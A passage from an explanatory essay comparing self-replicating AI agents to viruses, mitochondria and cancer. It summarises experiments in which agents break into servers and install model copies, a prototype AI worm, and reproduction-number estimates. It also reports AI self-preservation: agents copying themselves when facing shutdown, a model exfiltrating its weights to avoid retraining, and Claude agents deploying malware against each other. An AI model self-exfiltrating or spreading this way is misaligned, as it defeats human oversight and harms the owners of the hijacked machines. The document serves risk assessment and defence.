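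OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models than these and judged the risk of self-replication minimal. The results are hard to compare because the companies tested separate skills and, according to Pan and colleagues, published too little about their agent software. The Fudan agents also had an easier start than an escaped agent would, since a suitable machine was already available to them.

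The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the process but tests the steps separately. The institute gave models 11 simplified tasks, such as obtaining weights, buying computing power, and installing a model and keeping it running. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

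The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, but worse at installing themselves and staying installed. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps, for example, would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

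### Breaking in first

Researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole process, including the break-in, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They set up a target machine running a website with one deliberate security flaw, and told the agent where to find the site but not what the flaw was. The agent had to take control of the machine and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests.

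Agents running on open models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their weights, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
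| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |

The models sometimes refused to take part, but a criminal could retrain an open model not to refuse. The higher percentages are therefore more relevant to deliberate misuse, and the lower ones to models that nobody has tampered with.

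Claude Opus 4.6 had the most striking success rate, 81%, but it left behind copies of Qwen rather than of itself, so in these runs it was more like a person releasing a worm than like a worm. Opus stayed on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic could have cut it off, and any further spread would have depended on Qwen, which had a much lower success rate.

The results show how quickly models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run that it did not refuse, but got a working model running in only 16% of them. Opus 4.6, released three months later, took control in 97% and got a model running in 81%. Most of the improvement was therefore in installing the model, the step where AISI had found earlier models weakest. However, the samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 22% to 47%.

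The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine, in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next. They then stopped the experiment.

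One successful chain shows that this can happen but not how often. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of runs produced a first copy, 9% of runs starting from such a copy produced another, and 6% succeeded at the next step. The later targets had different flaws, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

All the targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and stored the login details the agent needed where few real websites would keep them. They also lacked the firewalls and monitoring that companies normally use. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and the success rates would presumably be much lower against well-defended machines.

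### A worm that works out its own attacks

A month later, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, reported a prototype of a complete AI worm. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave the machines the kinds of security weaknesses common in companies. On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation.

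Copies on machines with powerful enough graphics processors ran their own language models. Copies on weaker machines sent their questions to one of those models, much as the parasites in Tierra relied on their neighbours' code.

In the newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports that the worm succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a weakness, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at installing a copy, or about 37% overall. The worm still reached more than 37% of the network because when one copy failed to infect a machine, other copies tried again.

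The worm also exploited three weaknesses that were disclosed after its language model was trained, using the public notices about them. Many organisations had not installed the patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited, even though it had been available for months before either worm struck. A worm that acted within days of a disclosure would leave organisations much less time to patch.

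Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The network was also unusually vulnerable because the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves. But Guan and colleagues deliberately did not help the worm hide and built in features to contain it, so a criminal might produce a more effective one. Mogensen also quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, as saying that AI can help repair weaknesses as well as find them.

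### The reproduction number of an AI agent

Like a virus, an AI agent keeps spreading only if its reproduction number, R, stays above 1. A simple version of R for an agent is

R = attempts before removal × chance of success per attempt

For an invented example, suppose that an agent has a 33% chance against each target and makes four attempts before someone removes it. Then R = 4 × 0.33 ≈ 1.3, and the number of copies grows. If better security lowers the chance to 1%, the agent needs more than 100 attempts for R to exceed 1. (Qwen3.6-27B also scored 33%, but against easy targets, so that score says little about its chances on the internet.)

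An agent may have time to make a hundred attempts before it is detected. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a report by the security firm Mandiant in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, an agent would make 240 attempts in ten days. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, R would be 2.4.

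This assumes that the agent can find 240 suitable targets and is no easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation still shows how much the speed of removal matters. If defenders removed each copy after four days, it would make only 96 attempts, and R would fall to 0.96. The outbreak would eventually die out even though each attack was as likely to succeed as before. As with smallpox, defenders would not have to prevent every infection.

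The Toronto worm gives a rough idea of R in a laboratory. It started on one machine and reached about 20 others in about five generations, roughly as if each infected machine had infected 1.5 more. R was probably higher at first and lower later, as the worm ran out of machines. R would also fall on the internet as uninfected machines ran out, but the internet has far more machines than the laboratory's 33.

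### What holds back spread outside the laboratory

A working copy of Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring it would take 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A long transfer slows an agent down and makes it easier to notice. Smaller models spread more easily, and the best performer among the Qwen models was also the smallest.

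A shortage of suitable hosts is probably a bigger obstacle. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests ran on specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, and only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have anything similar. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding such servers that are also vulnerable. A virus is similarly limited when few of the cells it encounters carry the molecules it can attach to.

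Monitoring can catch an agent too, because very large transfers, busy processors and network searches all leave traces. However, AI companies move huge files and run busy processors every day. The agents in Palisade's tests also transferred and set up their copies in different ways, so defenders could not look for a single pattern.

An agent could rent a machine instead of breaking into one, but it would need money. The cheapest setup in Palisade's tests costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copy would have to earn that much to keep running, and more to pay for copies of its own. Cloud companies may also check their customers' identities, and AISI found in 2025 that models struggled to pass such checks. Stolen computing power is free, but its owner may notice and take it back.

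METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, considered obstacles like these in its 2024 analysis "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". It looked at agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to their multiplying on a large scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's analysis, argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. That claim is too strong, because shutting down a server still removes the copy on it. If defenders do this quickly enough to keep R below 1, the copies die out even if each one can replicate reliably.

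AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies as their models have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced its importance in 2024 and dropped it from the list of triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. The companies may have decided that other abilities matter more, but the low priority is not evidence that the risk is low.

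### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic returned to the subject on 12 October 2026, warning that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control.

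Anthropic found that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

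Anthropic also looked for a way around the shortage of powerful processors. Its researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion weights among them. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), a commentary that dismisses Anthropic's warning, puts the boxes' combined speed at 0.39 tokens a second.

At that speed, an attempt to capture one more box would take about three days if it needed 100,000 tokens. (This figure is an assumption, since some attempts might need far fewer.) A new copy would also need 15 boxes, so the formula for R becomes

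R = attempts before removal × chance of success / machines per copy

With a 33% chance per box, the agent would need at least 46 attempts for R to exceed 1, which would take over four months. Such a replicator could still spread if nobody looked for it, and few people check what else their TV box is doing. But defenders would have plenty of time to respond.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic built a private network of eight simulated Android devices and deliberately left a connection open without a password. An agent then tried to spread a smaller model across the network. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* ("AI could end up copying itself") reports that the smaller model reached all eight devices in four of five runs. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, told Townhall that the capable model spreading it ran on separate servers. The TV boxes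 ran a model slowly and the simulated devices received one easily, but no test combined the two.

Other experts disagree about how worried to be. In the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worries that a worm could improvise ways into devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that nobody yet knows how likely this kind of spread is.

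*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, in its summary of Bonifacic (2026), describes the threat as "less novel than it seems". A worm called Mirai is a good precedent. In 2016, it took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying factory passwords, without using AI. Mirai shows that insecure hosts are plentiful, but its program was tiny and could run on one device. An AI replicator would be larger and slower, and would have to make up for this by getting into devices that a fixed list of passwords cannot open.

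Anthropic's deadline depends on past progress continuing and on success in simplified tests carrying over to real devices, and neither is certain. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that the company also imagines a swarm of different models on different hardware. In such a swarm, the models that spread best could come to outnumber the rest, whereas exact copies of one model would give selection almost no variation to act on.

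### Whether an agent would try

In most of these tests, researchers told the agents to replicate. An agent that can replicate when asked may never do so unprompted, and by late 2025 AISI had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

Researchers have prompted AI agents to attempt self-copying by placing them in particular situations. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task learned that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself without explicit instruction. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

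SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a later Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on a shared program. Their goals conflicted because each had to rewrite the program in a different programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other. Anthropic said the experiment mirrored behaviour it had already seen in real use.

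The agents spread malware rather than their own weights, so this was not AI self-replication. But it supports the idea behind instrumental convergence, because the agents used a self-copying program to pursue a goal unrelated to copying. An agent might copy its own weights for a similar reason.

An AI worm also doesn't need a model with a goal of spreading, because a person can release the worm deliberately. Criminals and governments already use worms, and every model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is free to download. In the near future, this seems more likely than an agent escaping on its own initiative, since the person can choose the model, remove its tendency to refuse and supply the first machine it runs on.

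### How far an agent resembles a virus

An AI agent that spreads in this way would depend on its host much as a virus does, bringing its own weights and instructions but using somebody else's processor, electricity and network connection. It could reach only machines connected to the one it is on, just as a mosquito carries myxoma only to the rabbits it bites. Separating networks therefore works rather like quarantine.

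An agent that runs a host computer's processor at full speed can make more attempts to copy itself per hour, but the owner is more likely to notice. Similarly, a harsher strain of myxoma virus spreads faster but kills its host sooner. This balance shifts over generations in a virus, while an agent could slow down as soon as it found signs of monitoring.

An agent can change its behaviour within a single generation in several ways. The Toronto worm tried a different approach when one failed, and it used weaknesses that nobody had announced when its model was trained. A virus particle cannot choose which cell it meets, but an agent could look for machines with powerful processors and poor security. It might also earn money and rent a host openly, which has no real equivalent in viruses.

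These abilities make R harder to predict. Epidemiologists can often treat a virus's chance of transmission as roughly constant over a few weeks. But an agent might raise its chance of success by choosing easier targets, or gain more attempts by hiding, so a measurement of R could become outdated during an outbreak even without any mutation.

Defenders would also have an advantage, because copies of one model have the same weights and so probably share many weaknesses. In 2017, a security researcher halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that every copy checked before running. An AI worm might not have a kill switch like this, and its copies could respond differently to the same situation because a language model's output is partly random. But if the worm used an open model, defenders could download that model and test it in isolation to look for a trap that would catch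 most of the copies.

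## Mitochondria and cancer: how a larger body controls the replicators inside it

Nearly every human cell contains mitochondria, small structures that supply it with energy. They descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They still have a few genes and still divide, but they can't survive outside a cell. The body's cells can reproduce too, and cancer begins when some of them divide regardless of what the body needs. A body usually keeps its replicators under control from the start, whereas people fighting a computer worm have to chase copies that have already spread.

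### How a bacterium became part of a cell

About two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a microbe that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimate that the partnership had begun by about 2.2 billion years ago. They think the host already had a nucleus, the compartment that holds most of a complex cell's genes. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* gives evidence for the rival view that the bacterium's arrival caused cells to become more complex. Nobody knows whether the host swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded.

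The bacterium then lost nearly all its genes. According to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, between 1,000 and 3,000 of them disappeared or moved to the nucleus. Human mitochondria have 13 genes for proteins. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (Chen, Stefely and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most gene-rich mitochondria known have only 66.

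Mitochondria lost some genes because the host made them unnecessary. Others moved to the nucleus when fragments of mitochondrial DNA ended up there. If the cell could make the protein from the new copy and deliver it to the mitochondria, the old copy became redundant. About 99% of the proteins in human mitochondria now come from nuclear genes. The cell builds them outside the mitochondria, usually with a tag that directs them in.

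In *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024) explain that a cell saves energy by keeping a gene in its one nucleus rather than in its many copies of mitochondrial DNA. But they think a newly moved gene usually works slightly worse at first, so it can take over only by luck, in a small population. Genes hardly ever move in the opposite direction, so the nucleus could gradually gain control over the mitochondria even though each move was unlikely.

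The nucleus now holds the genes for the machinery that copies mitochondrial DNA and splits mitochondria in two. Mitochondria can divide inside a cell that isn't dividing, but their descendants outlive the body only by getting into its offspring, which in humans happens through the mother's eggs. A mitochondrion that made its host infertile would therefore end its own line too.

No mitochondrion is known to have returned to independent life, which would require about a thousand proteins that it has no genes for. An AI agent that runs on a closed model is in a similar position, because the model's developer keeps the weights. An agent with access to its own weights is more like the bacterium that mitochondria evolved from, which had the genes it needed to live independently.

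### Why mitochondria make some plants sterile

Plants and their mitochondria still have a conflict over pollen. Most flowering plants pass on mitochondria through their seeds but not their pollen, so making pollen doesn't help a mitochondrial gene spread. In many species, some plants have a mitochondrial gene that stops them from making working pollen. Botanists call this cytoplasmic male sterility.

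Suppose that an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds, and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. Each of these 200 seeds has a 50% chance of inheriting a particular copy of a nuclear gene from the plant, so that copy reaches about 100 of them. A mitochondrial gene also reaches 100 seeds, all of them the plant's own. Now suppose that a mitochondrial gene makes a plant male-sterile, and the plant uses the resources it saves on pollen to make ten more seeds. Its mitochondrial genes reach 110 seeds, but a particular copy of a nuclear gene reaches only about 55. The mitochondrial gene for sterility therefore spreads at the expense of the plant's nuclear genes.

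As sterile plants become common, pollen becomes scarce, and any plant that makes it fathers more seeds. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen, often by blocking the sterility gene's instructions. In wild thyme and some other species, sterile and fertile plants still grow side by side.

So even after two billion years inside other cells, and with nearly all its proteins encoded in the nucleus, a mitochondrion can carry a gene that works against its host. This conflict exists because mitochondrial and nuclear genes reach the next generation by different routes. AI products also spread separately from their users, through sales. A chatbot that discouraged lonely people from making friends might keep more subscribers, and its developer might then build the next version on it, even though users were worse off.

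### Whether humans and AI could reproduce as one unit

Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks that people and AI could merge much as the archaeon and the bacterium did. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he calls such a merger "imminently realizable". Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs themselves met Lewontin's conditions, so they would need to have offspring pairs that resembled them.

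Humans already meet these conditions. Rainey argues that AI systems would need only a rule about copying to meet them too. Whenever people had a child, someone would copy what the parents' AI systems had learned from them onto the child's device. Laws or customs could require this, and some families already hand down phones with their apps and data.

He illustrates the effect of an outside rule with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put an equal mixture into each of 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 least yellow wells and started 60 new ones with two samples of about 100 cells from each of the rest. After 35 rounds, yellow communities survived. When the researchers chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every well.

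The rule made selection act on the mixture, although neither strain had any tendency to cooperate. Rainey expects partners under such a rule to evolve to depend on each other until they no longer need the rule. Theoretical models support this, but the experiment didn't test it because the researchers applied the rule throughout.

In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes three routes that human–AI evolution could take. In the first, AI systems don't reproduce or become part of what evolves, but they affect which people reproduce, for example by influencing how people communicate and make decisions. Dairy farming changed selection on humans in a similar way, by favouring people who could digest milk as adults. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this first route.

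In the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI systems from their parents. Only these two routes could produce a new evolutionary individual, because only in them would the human–AI pair have its own offspring.

The third route would be extremely slow. At the rate calculated earlier for a trait with a 3% advantage, selection among families would take nearly 20,000 years, while AI companies replace their models within months. A company could also erase the differences between families by updating everyone's system at once. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) says that devices and operating systems can change as long as children inherit what their parents' systems have learned. This addresses the problem of updates, but the length of a human generation would still limit the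 speed of selection.

Businesses could evolve much faster. Rainey suggests that a firm could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. Thore Schönfeldt's short abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, develops this idea. Schönfeldt is a student at the University of Vienna whom Rainey thanks for ideas about business structures. Firms would not have to wait for children to grow up, and could keep the staff who followed the AI's routines and replace the rest.

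This seems the most plausible version of the idea, though franchises have copied their routines to new sites for decades without their staff and manuals merging into a single organism. AI would make the copying cheaper and more complete, but people would still own the firms, at least at first, and could change the routines.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that the later paper only sets out how to recognise a merger and doesn't predict one. A merged unit also wouldn't have to think as one, because selection can act on a group with no shared mind, as Shi points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026). Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI, and says nobody has established the highest, in which the person and the AI maintain and revise the same memories of events.

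### Which partner would be subordinate

The archaeon's descendants supplied the nucleus, and the bacterium became what Rainey calls an "energetic workhorse". He warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate. If selection acted on humans and AI as a pair, control would go to whichever was better placed to coordinate reproduction and the flow of information, regardless of which had created the other.

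At present, AI systems look more like the mitochondria than the host cell, because they run inside institutions that people built, and people decide how many copies to make. But if control depends on who holds the instructions, humans are in the position of the mitochondria, which lost genes to the nucleus, because people are now moving skills and decisions into software. This transfer could be hard to reverse. A gene seldom moved successfully to the nucleus, but once it had, it almost never came back. Software can copy a skill in seconds, whereas retraining people to do a job they have forgotten takes years.

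Unlike bacteria, people can see this happening and decide to keep some skills, as airlines do when they have pilots practise flying without the autopilot. But the practice costs money, and a competitor that skips it may be cheaper.

A subordinate partner can also stop being essential. Chen and colleagues describe a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, that appears to have lost its mitochondria altogether. It lives without oxygen, and its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that let them do one of the mitochondria's vital jobs without them. Robots could similarly make human labour dispensable to AI systems.

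### How cells escape the body's control

A body's cells have nearly the same genes, but in animals only eggs and sperm pass them on to the next generation. A liver cell helps copies of its genes survive by helping to keep the body alive. If a mutation makes the cell divide more than it should, its descendants can outnumber their neighbours. Lewontin's conditions then hold inside the body, and selection favours the cells that divide fastest and survive best.

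*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) reviews the body's defences against cancer. Enzymes repair damaged DNA. If the damage is too great, a protein called p53 can stop the cell from dividing again or make it kill itself. Some cells also kill themselves when they come loose from the tissue around them. Cancer cells have to get past several of these checks, and about half of human cancers have mutations in the gene for p53.

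Several checks work much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given cell, and that a body has 30 trillion cells:

| Checks that fail together | Expected number of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.00003 |

But the failures are not independent. Ellery notes that when certain repair genes stop working, the mutation rate rises a hundredfold or more. If every failure in the table became 100 times as likely, all three checks would fail together in about 30 cells. A cell that gets past one check may also multiply, so there are more cells in which the next check could fail. Layers of security around an AI agent are not independent either if one stolen password opens several of them.

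A cancer can kill its host even though it depends on the host completely and normally dies with it. This is a serious problem for the argument that a replicator will spare whatever it depends on. Selection among a tumour's cells favours the ones that multiply now, and the host's death comes too late to change that.

The body's defences are good because animals with poor ones tended to die before they had many offspring. This selection has acted on a huge number of bodies over hundreds of millions of years. Human society has no comparable history of controlling AI, and there is only one world economy, so people can't rely on trial and error if a single failure could be disastrous.

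### Tumours that outlive their first host

A few cancers have outlived the animal they started in. The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial, can catch a facial tumour when another devil bites it, because the tumour cells themselves move from one animal to the next. These cells all descend from a cell in a single devil that died long ago.

Biologists first saw the disease in 1996. The tumours interfere with eating and can spread to other organs, and they kill nearly every infected devil, usually within a year. Local populations have fallen by around 80% on average. Genetic studies suggest that each infected devil once infected three or four others, and that the number has since fallen to about one, so the disease may persist at a stable level rather than drive the species extinct. In 2014, researchers found a second contagious devil tumour, which had arisen separately.

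A similar cancer has spread between dogs for thousands of years, mostly through mating, and others infect clams, mussels and related shellfish. Such cancers are rare because a tumour needs a way into another animal, and the new host's immune system normally destroys foreign cells. Devils often bite each other's faces, and the first tumour's cells hide the markers that would identify them as foreign.

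Rainey uses these tumours to show that a new evolving lineage can come from inside an existing organism and still harm it. The tumour came from a devil, but that didn't protect devils from it. By the same reasoning, being made by people and trained on human writing wouldn't by itself keep a self-replicating AI system friendly.

A breakaway lineage can end up helping the group reproduce. Rainey also describes experiments in which mutant bacteria that exploited a group came to act as its seeds, founding new groups much as eggs and sperm found new bodies. This happened under conditions that favored groups that reproduced. People would have to create and maintain similar conditions for AI before they could count on the same result.

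### A counter for self-replicating machines

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants to send self-replicating machines to the Moon to build industry from local materials. To stop them from multiplying without limit, he proposes copying another of the body's defences.

Human chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that protect them. In most cells, a telomere loses 50 to 200 DNA letters each time the cell divides. If it starts with 12,500 letters, loses 150 per division and stops working properly at 5,000, the cell can divide

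(12,500 − 5,000) / 150 = 50 times

which matches the roughly 50 divisions that biologists observe, known as the Hayflick limit. Cells that produce eggs and sperm avoid the limit with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. So do 85–90% of tumours, and most of the others lengthen their telomeres in another way.

Ellery's machines would store their instructions in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, a machine would physically remove one memory cell from its own tail, and its offspring would receive the shortened tail. When the tail ran out, copying would stop. The parent has to shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing biological cell, it still exists after making a copy.

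If every machine makes r offspring per generation and none breaks down, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

Even a fairly low limit allows a lot of machines:

| Generations allowed | One offspring per generation | Two offspring per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1.6 million |
| 24 | 17 million | 282 billion |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^23 |

(Ellery gives 424 billion for two offspring and 24 generations, but his formula gives 282 billion.)

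The body's own limit on cell division is just as loose. Fifty doublings would turn one cell into about 10^15, more than 30 times as many as a human body contains. If all its cells survived, a tumour could therefore kill someone long before they reached the limit. Most tumours need telomerase because many of their cells die, so the survivors have to divide more often to replace them. The limit works as one of several defences but would be a poor one by itself.

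The counter can also fail. Ellery thinks it would be reliable if each machine made one offspring per generation. To allow two, he has to add a second counter, and if that one malfunctions, a machine could keep copying itself without limit, which he compares to cancer. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus in each machine that would activate if the machine began a third offspring. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural network so that it could only output its own settings.

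A cap on the total would be safer than a cap on generations. The first machine could carry 1,000 physical tokens. Making a copy would use up one token, and the parent would share the rest with its offspring. There could never be more than 1,001 machines, however they divided the tokens, unless one of them learned to make more.

Neither method would work for an AI model if the counter were part of the file. Copying the file would also copy the counter or the tokens, and anyone with an old version could start over from that. An agent able to edit its own software might delete them. Cancer cells can disable their counters in a similar way because every cell carries the genes for the checks that restrain it, whereas mitochondria can't alter the genes in the nucleus that they depend on. The equivalent for AI would be to put the limit outside the model, for example by having data centres refuse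 to run any copy that an outside register had not approved. This would not limit copies running on other people's hardware.
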